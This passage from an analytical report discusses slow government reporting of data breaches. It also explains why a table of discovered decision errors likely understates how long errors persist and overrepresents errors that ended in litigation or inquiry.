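Public bodies may also be slow to report even when the law requires it. Australian government agencies took an average of 108 days to notify the privacy regulator of data breaches, compared with three days for companies, according to an analysis in Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026). The analysis was done by a security firm and covers data breaches rather than wrong decisions, so it is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to expect much from a reporting duty alone.

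### Errors nobody has found

The table can include only errors that someone has discovered, so it may understate how long errors usually run. If every fault had a 5 percent chance of discovery each year, the average fault would run for 20 years. After ten years, people would have found about 40 percent of the faults, and those would have run for about five years on average, a quarter of the true average.

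The table also leaves out some errors because they were fixed quickly. An insurer that notices a wrong price on the first morning can correct it without telling anyone. Lawsuits and public inquiries leave dated documents, so the table probably has too many errors that ended in a lawsuit or inquiry, and it may exaggerate how often lawyers and judges find errors.

These cases therefore cannot show how long a typical error lasts. A similar table made in 2022 would have left out the Medicaid household error, which was already about eight years old in some states.
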